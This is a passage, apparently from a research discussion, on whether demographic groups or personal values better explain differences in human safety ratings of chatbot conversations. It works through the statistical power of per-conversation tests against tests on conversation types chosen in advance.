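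The comparison gives values some advantage, because the descriptions come from ratings on the same kind of task and already contain evidence of how the person judges. A stricter test would use a questionnaire about values, completed before any rating. The result still suggests that a developer who wants to represent different views of safety should not rely on demographic balance alone.

Defenders of demographic analysis can reply that a small average effect may hide large effects on particular items. Suppose the rates for two groups of equal size differ by 35 percentage points on one conversation in 20 and not at all on the others. Their overall rates differ by less than 2 points. Group membership explains well under 1% of the variance across all conversations, but about 12% on the conversations where the groups differ. A chatbot that jokes about lynching could offend many Black users without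 noticeably changing the averages.

The reply is correct, but testing every conversation is a poor way to find those conversations when the groups are this small. In a set of 350 conversations, about 17 would have the 35-point gap. With 25 raters per group, separate tests would detect about 13 of them and wrongly flag about 17 others, so more than half of the flagged conversations would be false positives.

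Choosing the type of conversation in advance works much better. If the analyst predicts that the groups will differ on jokes about racial violence, averaging over the 17 conversations of that type gives a standard error of about 7 points. With the same 50 people, the 35-point gap is then nearly five standard errors from zero.
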